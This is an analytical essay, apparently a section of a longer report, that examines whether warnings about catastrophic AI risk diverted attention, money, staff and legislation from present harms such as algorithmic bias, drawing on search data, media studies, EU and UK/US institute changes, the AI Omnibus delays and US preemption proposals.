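The spring of 2023 offers a rough natural experiment. Within ten weeks, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest models, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. If such warnings draw attention away from other causes, people working on bias should have noticed a drop that year.

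Public interest in present harms mostly didn't fall after AI extinction risk was in the news. Google searches for prominent critics such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, and for organisations like the Algorithmic Justice League, stayed about as high as before, and some rose. Searches for "algorithmic bias" also rose. On Twitter, Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan all suddenly gained followers around the time of the news coverage, perhaps because journalists wanted someone to disagree with Geoffrey Hinton.

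But ChatGPT had come out the previous November and was raising interest in everything to do with AI. In a simple causal model that controls for that general interest, most effects are tiny. When searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rise by about 0.3, searches for copyright fall by about 0.3, and searches for most other topics don't change measurably. Copyright covers much besides AI, and the model assumes that nothing other than general interest in AI drives both kinds of search. The results can rule out a collapse in interest in present harms but not a small decline.

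Newer search data also weaken the hypothesis. Trippenbach and colleagues tracked Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center's statement came out, and were otherwise very low. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, each time after news of a death linked to a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. This suggests that news of a present harm led people to search for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile, and such data are weak evidence of who will still care a year later.

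Money didn't dry up either, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $0.57 million over five years in 2021. The same month it gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1.1 million over two years, against $1 million over three years in 2021. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the extinction statement. (Research funding today is a different matter, and a larger one.)

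Environmental politics is sometimes offered as a parallel. Campaigners warn of climate catastrophe, and few people accuse them of distracting from dirty air. That might be because the warnings don't distract from it, or because hardly anyone in the movement cares about air quality but not the climate. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so the accusation wouldn't be absurd. But rich countries largely dealt with their air before they turned to the climate, so the parallel doesn't settle much. Trippenbach and his colleagues use the same history to argue that air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into a single agenda, though they call it a guide to thinking, not a prediction.

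### What the newspapers printed

Journalists relay experts' views to the public, and complaints about their coverage are easy to find. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says that after ChatGPT's release the media "was flooded with doomsday scenarios", and cites *TIME*'s June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity".

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described a negative effect of AI. About 25% covered economic harm, 13.6% privacy, 13.0% discrimination and bias, and 7.24% existential risk. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

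These shares are approximate. A language model sorted the articles and agreed only moderately with human coders, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six broad categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases the humans had marked. They also lost most of the original articles to paywalls and dead links. More importantly, the figures pool almost three years, so a surge of stories about catastrophe in May and June 2023 would barely show, and a magazine cover counts the same as a paragraph on page nine. The data show that existential risk did not dominate coverage over the whole period, but they can't show whether coverage of bias shrank while existential risk was getting more attention.

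*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's second study, compares American outlets by political leaning and shows that "bias" doesn't refer to a single concern either. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI's harms, against 24.9% of left-leaning outlets' articles. The right-leaning outlets complained of chatbots slanted against conservatives and of an image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour, while the left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. A legislator responding to coverage of "AI bias" could therefore focus on very different problems, depending on which newspapers she read.

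Sweden is a good place to look for distraction, because two of the best-known people warning about catastrophe, Häggström and the physicist Max Tegmark, are Swedish and appear in the national press. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Three of the team divided these up and coded them by hand for the kind of risk each one stressed. From 2022 onwards, writers put more weight on short-term, concrete risks. Distraction would have produced the opposite trend, though the sample is small and the team calls its findings preliminary.

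### Whether politicians followed

Bruinsma and colleagues also found that academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, companies 15 and politicians only 14. They cite an older finding that in the 1980s and 1990s Swedish voters took their opinions on computers and robotics from the parties, rather than the reverse. If opinions on AI form the same way, a survey of the public examines the wrong people. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. California's legislature passed SB 1047, its bill on catastrophic risk, in August 2024, when hardly anyone was searching for "AI regulation".

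Government action after the spring of 2023 offers mixed evidence on this question. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered powerful models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights in the same months. President Trump later rescinded the order, ending whatever protection it gave against either kind of harm.

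The Bletchley Park summit is better evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British government said beforehand that present harms were best handled through existing international processes and national ones. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice gave much the same reason in 2025 for moving discrimination off their compulsory list. That reason is fair if those processes exist and work. However, a summit makes no law, and Britain's plans for regulating AI contained little on any kind of harm.

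Parliamentary debate is the closest step to legislation at which public alarm might have an effect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that in 2023 the Conservative MP Damian Collins brought up an open letter about AI during a debate on a data protection bill. He used it to argue that companies should have to show their systems are safe, and that the burden "must not just be on the user" to prove harm. That rule would help somebody in Derek Mobley's position at least as much as it would restrain a frontier laboratory. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones complained that the government's plan amounted to "toothless exhortation" by sectoral regulators and failed to regulate AI development where no regulator existed. In both speeches, alarm about advanced AI served as an argument for regulating AI more widely. Two speeches are only anecdotal evidence, and a count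 of which harms members raised before and after spring 2023 would be much better.

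## Money, researchers and the remits of public AI institutes

Concern about one harm can spread to another, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Suppose a foundation moves $3 million a year from audits of hiring software to research on rogue models. The auditors lose that money even if everyone at the foundation cares about discrimination as much as before. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the distraction argument in roughly these terms, as a complaint that a focus on extinction risk diverts finite talent, funding and attention from harms that are already happening.

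### When one priority would crowd out another

Across all funders, one priority crowds out the other only if the total is more or less fixed, as in Häggström's example of two neighbouring fields, and the same resources could serve either priority. Money can be spent on either, but people often can't do both kinds of work. A virologist who checks whether a chatbot gives useful advice on pathogens would not otherwise be auditing CV software, whereas an engineer who builds tests for language models could do either job.

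The best evidence of crowding out would be a yearly record of each funder's total giving and how much went to each field. If grants for catastrophic risk jumped in 2023 and grants for work on bias fell while the total stayed level, that would look like crowding out. If both rose, funding for work on bias might still have risen faster without the competition, so it would help to compare funders that took up catastrophic risk with funders that didn't. The equivalent for researchers is a record of who left one field for the other, and for regulators, the hours their staff spend on each kind of case. Most of the published evidence instead covers who writes papers with whom.

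### Half the researchers on both sides of a divide

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They used a language model to remove irrelevant matches and kept 6,442 papers. They classed a paper with only safety terms as pure safety, one with only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then linked authors who had written together and found that 83.1% of the links were within one field.

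Their table makes the fields look much less separate. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 27% had worked only on safety, 22% only on ethics, and 51% on both, even though five in six collaborations stay within one field.

The answer seems to lie in how Roytburg and Miller counted. They report that safety authors kept 73.5% of their links inside their field and ethics authors 68.2%. Those two figures give exactly 83.1% overall if every link joins people labelled either safety or ethics, with no mixed authors at all. So the headline figure apparently either leaves out the people who work on both or puts each of them on one side. (The 51% exaggerates in the other direction, since a single paper with terms from both lists makes an author mixed. Among all 20,690 authors, including those with one paper, the share is 18.3%.)

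Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their results table, which counts authors instead of papers, the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from a few people writing many papers with many colleagues. Their better evidence of a real gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs are linked within five steps, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

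### What a language model counted as disengagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what the papers contain. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many of them preprints, for a total of 3,555. GPT-6 Luna, a language model made by OpenAI, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two scales. One measured engagement, meaning how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. The other measured integration, meaning how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which gave them four categories:

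| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side. This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other camp to step aside come from that side, but 26 is very few out of nearly 1,800 papers.

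To check the model, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a middling 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check. Their sample also included only 100 of the roughly 3,400 papers labelled as disengaged, so a few dozen engaged papers could be mislabelled among the rest.

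The word "disengagement" is a bigger problem than the scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scale gives the lowest score to any paper that never mentions the other field. This applies to 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. The omission need not be deliberate, since a paper on fair credit scoring has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI.

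### Why a gap between fields isn't a contest

Infrequent co-authorship between two fields doesn't show that one is taking resources from the other. Dentists and cardiologists seldom write papers together, but whether dentistry takes money from cardiology depends on the hospital's budget. Fields that rarely collaborate can both grow, and close colleagues can compete for the same grant. If the camps compete for researchers' time, the competition should be strongest among people who could work on either subject. These are the mixed authors, whom the 83.1% figure seems to obscure.

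Neither study tracked funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding, but they do not analyse funding and concede that it may be a main cause of open confrontation. The Ford Foundation's grants to two organisations working on bias did not fall in 2023, but two grantees are too few to show what happened across the field.

Anyone adding up grants would also have to decide whether each one belongs to AI safety or AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields work on transparency, the reliability of tests and weak governance. A grant to develop better audits of language models could count as either, so the totals would depend a good deal on who classified the grants.

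### Who works at the EU's AI Office

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Counts of the safety unit from the summer of 2026 are a little lower, at 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays Politico. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance at 71 people combined. That leaves between 30 and 35 in the compliance unit, so the two units are close in size.

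This is not a ratio of work on catastrophe to work on bias, because national authorities will police most hiring software. A fair comparison would have to count their inspectors in all 27 countries and the share of their time spent on AI. Even that comparison would be provisional, because the duties for hiring software have been postponed and the inspectors have no cases under them yet.

About half of the AI Office's staff work in neither unit. The European Commission lists four other units, including "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination", which, judging by their names, mainly promote the technology. An official who needed staff to work on discrimination could move them from those four units before moving any of the 40 or so people who monitor frontier models.

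The shortage is still real. In early 2024 the Commission estimated that the new office would need about 100 staff, 20 transferred internally and 80 from elsewhere, and said its budget up to 2027 contained no additional money for it (Euronews, 2024). The same directorate was then hiring more than 100 people to enforce the EU's rules on online platforms, which it later used to investigate X over sexual images made with Grok. In this case, at least, enforcement against a present harm and oversight of frontier models drew on the same budget, but both teams were growing. According to an opinion piece in European Business Review, published about half a year before the rules on general-purpose models took effect, some 30 people were working on the AI Act, less than half of today's 71.

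More staff are coming, though accounts differ on when. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 additional people as part of the July launch, while Politis expects about 40 new posts across the two units during 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

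The small pool of experts may matter more than the budget. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, its early recruits included a researcher from Oxford and the RAND Corporation, one from Google, and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government. This small sample suggests that offices focused on catastrophic risk are competing for staff with each other and with the companies they oversee, but not obviously with anyone who studies bias.

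### Britain takes bias out of the remit

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that the institute was mainly meant to study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over a superintelligent system, but that it also focused partly on harms to society, including misinformation and bias.

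In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was addressing these issues through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination.

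How much this changed depends on what the institute had been doing. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). Kyle said that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, whose headline quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. If both officials were right, the institute gave up little more than a line in its description. Its spending on bias before February 2025 would show whether they were, but Kyle's letter gives no figures for that or for the programmes that were supposed to take over.

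Those programmes don't look like a full replacement either. As Kyle described them, they support remedies for discrimination and help the economy adopt AI responsibly. Neither task obviously includes testing a frontier model for bias before release, which the institute had been well placed to do.

But the institute still addressed some present harms. Kyle set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and named fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. Both already harm people, and neither requires a frontier model. The change favoured harms caused by criminals or enemies over those caused by an employer's ordinary use of flawed software, such as the harm Derek Mobley alleges.

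### The American institute loses its name twice

The Biden administration set up a similar body inside the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from "safety" to "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. By the autumn of 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, which probably explains the new name.

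CAISI's funding did not change when it was renamed. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million by including part of a government loan, and reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. That would make the British budget a little under $90 million. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also pays for work on AI safety. A House committee has approved a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

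The centre still tests frontier models, but companies and other agencies have no legal duty to act on what it finds. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. That month the government also restricted Anthropic's most capable models, days after the centre had tested one of them. According to Transformer, the centre's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

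Political control has since tightened. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. According to the article, an unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been told to answer informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

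### Catastrophic-risk priorities or politics

Concern about catastrophe partly explains the British decision. Kyle justified it by citing the rapid growth of AI abilities that matter to national security, and he ended his letter with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks might come "from the models themselves". The decision ended the work on bias but kept the work that the catastrophic-risk camp cares about most.

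However, it does not explain the timing well. British ministers gave the institute its partial brief on bias in 2023, when they were most publicly alarmed about extinction. A different government took the brief away fifteen months later. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", three days after an international AI summit in Paris, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* noted. Fortune compared his tone with the American government's calls not to be risk-averse about AI. It is also hard to see why a government trying to free up experts on pathogens would drop "freedom of speech".

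Some people who worry about advanced AI disliked the change too. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called it a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". It pointed out that safety covers accidental failures, as in aviation, whereas security usually implies an attacker. Loss of control fits "safety" better. On the present-harms side, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military and national security uses of frontier AI.

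The American case is stronger evidence against the idea that one camp simply beat the other. If advocates on catastrophic risk had captured the government's agenda, the office that tests frontier models should have gained money and authority, but its appropriation stayed at $10 million, it lost three leaders in about a year, and it had to stop publishing. Each government's politics better explains what happened in both countries. In Britain, ministers kept the risks they could describe as threats to national security, and catastrophic misuse fits that description much more easily than a biased hiring tool does. That gave the priorities of the catastrophic-risk camp political protection that the other camp's lacked, though the British institute, which had the larger budget, could probably have afforded to keep a few people working on bias.

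## Competition for legislative time and political bargains

A British minister took bias out of his AI institute's remit without a vote in Parliament. Legislators have to pass bills, and rules on one kind of harm can displace rules on the other in three ways. A bill on catastrophic risk can use up the committee hours and votes that a bill on discrimination needed, or the reverse. Legislators can postpone one set of duties while the other starts on time. They can also bargain away one set of rules to get the other passed.

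It is hard to prove that one bill crowded out another, because that requires showing that the losing bill would otherwise have passed. Dates prove that a duty was postponed, but the reason may be unrelated to the duties that stayed on schedule. A bargain would be the clearest evidence of a trade-off. If a single bill created duties for frontier models and cancelled state rules against discrimination, readers could see in it what job applicants had lost and what the government had gained in return.

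### A crowded calendar

One draft bill in Congress looks a little like crowding out. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Most of its rules concerned frontier models, but it also would have required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the share of job losses due to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

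In July the sponsors moved first on the frontier part, which deals with catastrophic risk, by introducing it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only companies that train very large models, so it leaves out the notice to workers. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, said that Congress needed a bill that could "actually pass" and called this one only a first step. Another, Scott Peters, said the window for good AI policy was closing.

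But nothing suggests that the layoff notice would have become law if the frontier bill had not existed. Members of Congress have introduced five major bills on chatbots and others on elections and financial scams, but have enacted very little. The main obstacle seems to be disagreement rather than a lack of time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also cites a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from their committees.

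European lawmakers can move quickly when a deadline forces them to. The European Commission published a package of changes to EU digital law on 19 November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers split off the part on AI and rushed it through, while changes to data protection law remained under negotiation. The AI part, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers had hurried to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start six days later.

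### What the AI Omnibus moved

| Rules in the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including the most powerful | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
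| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Rules for frontier models stayed on schedule, while rules to protect job applicants were delayed by another 16 months. On its face, the delay prioritises catastrophic risk over present harms.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the date was postponed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. It adds that keeping the original date could make compliance much more expensive.

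Developers of frontier models have had a finished Code of Practice since July 2025, whereas vendors of hiring software still lack finished standards. The Commission appointed experts to lead the drafting of the Code, while European standards bodies write the standards and national governments set up the authorities. A faster or slower Code would therefore have made little difference to the standards or the authorities. The Commission could have been a bottleneck, however, since it oversaw the Code and also owed companies guidance on the high-risk rules. A record of how its officials divided their hours would show whether it was.

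The official reason for the delay fits some of the duties poorly. Lawmakers postponed all the high-risk requirements, including the duties of employers who use the software. An employer doesn't need a European technical standard to tell workers that a program is judging them, or to put a trained person in charge of it. Lawmakers could have let those duties start in August 2026 and delayed only the ones that depend on standards.

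The delay also enlarges the exemption for tools already on sale when the rules start. Selling a single unit before then exempts later units of the same design, and vendors now have 16 more months to do so.

The lawmakers also did not adopt the Commission's original plan, which tied the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that they chose fixed dates instead. An applicant at least knows when the duties are due to start, but if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

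Some critics complain that the Omnibus left too much of the AI Act in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the high-risk rules are too burdensome for companies and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so Brussels has only gained time. White & Case similarly advises businesses that the delay gives them longer to prepare but doesn't materially reduce what they must do. On Raposo's account, the present-harms camp has kept nearly everything it won in 2024, though those rules will apply later than planned, provided the new dates hold.

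### The same act against a present harm

The Omnibus is poor evidence of a general preference for catastrophic risk, because it also contains the new ban on sexual images. Lawmakers described non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, chiefly against women, and pointed to the spread of "nudification" apps. The ban starts a year before the postponed hiring rules. They also extended the permission to process sensitive data when checking for bias to employers and other users of high-risk systems, and to companies whose systems are not high-risk. (Privacy campaigners may not count that as a gain.)

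The postponed rules seem to be the ones that more companies objected to or could not yet comply with. Duties for high-risk AI systems fall on vendors, banks, schools and employers across the economy. Duties for the most powerful models fall on perhaps 15 developers, and hardly any business wants to defend nudification apps in public.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a frontier developer sold a CV-screening tool based on its own model, the Office would normally supervise both. National authorities can ask the Office to act on such a system, and it then has four months to say whether it will. So the staff who monitor frontier models may later have to handle complaints about hiring software as well, and the Commission would then have to choose between the two kinds of work or hire more people. The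 preamble calls for adequate staff but leaves funding to the normal budget process.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In the United States, the question of a bargain arises because Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. Republicans first tried to do this without offering much in return, by putting a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in a budget bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

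President Trump then tried executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its requests covered child safety, copyright and liability as well as preemption, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

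Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination came under the most direct attack. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice. EPIC, a privacy group, said the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this.

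Job applicants in Colorado therefore lost protection, and nobody got a rule on frontier models in exchange. Businesses had been pressing for a weaker law since at least 2025, so the federal lawsuit may not have been decisive.

The administration also opposed a state bill on catastrophic risk. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and popular chatbots to have child protection plans. On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The White House's opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration wanted to trade bias rules for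 frontier rules.

### The nearest thing to a swap

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 came closest. Large developers would have had to publish a plan for catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and undergo an audit by a licensed verifier every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. In return, for three years states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general laws.

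The draft drew its line between developing AI and using it, so who lost protection would have depended on how courts interpreted that line. Illinois's ban on AI discrimination in hiring, which applies to employers, would probably have survived. A state law requiring a vendor like Workday to remove bias from its model during training might well not have survived. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the line would be hard to draw for state laws, including some employment laws, that put duties on both developers and users.

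Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI safety, argued in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that only developers can correct a biased model and only their records can prove the bias. That goes too far, because an employer can compare the software's results for different groups and stop using it, and Derek Mobley's disparate impact claim also rests on results. But the organization is right that records of how a developer trained a model can be the best evidence of what went wrong, and states might have lost the power to demand them.

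Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project described the draft as the trade that the present-harms camp fears. She told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that it "trades away" laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". The draft did include audits and daily fines, but she presumably meant that these would not help a person whom a credit-scoring program had turned down.

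The state laws most clearly in danger, however, were those on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would leave those laws alone, but the sponsors' own explanation is more reliable. Under the proposed bargain, the catastrophic-risk camp would give up the state laws it had won in exchange for a federal version of them.

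For that reason the draft had opponents in both camps. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable" at a press conference hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He rejected the draft even though it contained much of what his side wanted. It also put his side's own state laws at stake, so solidarity with the other camp explains only part of his refusal.

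Other proposals covered both subjects or dealt with them separately. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, published in March 2026, would have replaced many state rules with federal ones on both kinds of harm. Developers would have had to take part in government evaluations before release and audit high-risk systems for bias, according to the National Law Review. Dean Ball, a policy writer who supports preempting state rules for developers with uniform national ones, wrote a model statute that expressly preserves state civil rights law.

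### The bargain gets smaller

By the time the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, they had narrowed what states would give up. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill overrides state law only in the areas where it creates federal duties. States could not impose new duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Rules for employers and other users would survive, along with general civil rights law and protections for children. The bill would also let the federal government restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The student in The Progressive found that the state laws lacked this kind of power.

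In this version, the bargain divides authority over catastrophic risk between the federal government and the states. It would not affect job applicants, so someone worried about hiring software has no particular reason to care about the outcome.

After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, the terms changed again. Trahan's revised summary of 19 November proposed a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. A floor would deny industry most of what it wanted from a federal law, but Trahan may have to restore some of that because the new Senate majority, 56 to 44, is short of the 60 votes that most bills need.

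Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, suggested a different arrangement at a panel in December, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. States would keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Legislators would not have to trade action on one kind of harm for action on the other. The weakness for the present-harms camp is that protection would depend on each state's legislature. A job applicant in a state without a strong law on hiring software would still have only the older federal anti-discrimination statutes.

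### Do companies prefer rules against catastrophe?

The present-harms camp suspects that companies prefer to talk about catastrophic risk, partly because rules aimed at it cost them less. Rules on frontier models apply to a few companies, which mostly write their own safety plans, and a first fine under state law is trivial for the largest of them. A strict law on hiring software can drive away a vendor's customers and expose it to lawsuits by people like Mobley.

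AI companies' behaviour in California fits a simpler explanation, that their support depends on how much a bill demands of them. OpenAI was among the companies that fought SB 1047, which included rules on shutdown and liability. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which also addressed catastrophic risk but had neither set of rules.

SB 813 is a useful comparison because its terms changed while legislators were working on it. The immunity from lawsuits in the 2025 version might have been worth far more to a developer than the cost of certification, so a company could sensibly have supported that version and ignored the one Newsom signed. AB 1405 is barely a test of the claim, since its costs fall on the auditors.

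Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". The companies chose this promise, which no court can enforce, over a statute. The accord's full title refers to "Super Intelligence", but the administration was by then using that term for AI in general, so the title is weak evidence that the companies put catastrophic risk ahead of bias.

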